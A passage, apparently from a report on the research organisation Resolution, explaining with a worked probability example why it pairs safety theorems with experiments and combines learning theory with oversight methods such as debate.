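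Combining a theorem with experiments that test its assumptions could be worth more than either alone. Suppose a theorem implies a 1% chance of a serious failure if its assumptions hold well enough, the chance is 20% if they don't, and a developer is 60% sure that they do. The overall chance is 8.6%. Improving the theorem so that it implies a 0.1% chance only lowers the total to 8.1%, while experiments that make the developer 90% sure of the assumptions lower it to 2.9%. But without the theorem, the developer would not know which assumptions to test.

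The plan also combines different branches of theory. In Resolution's account, learning theory may show when and how to intervene in training, but oversight methods such as debate are needed to determine what behaviour to aim for. Those methods need learning theory to show whether training can reach the safe equilibrium. Resolution says it knows of no single approach that is very likely to succeed, and that every one of its bets could fail. It plans to look for obstacles as well as solutions, and is staying independent of the AI companies partly so that it can warn people more loudly if it finds only obstacles.
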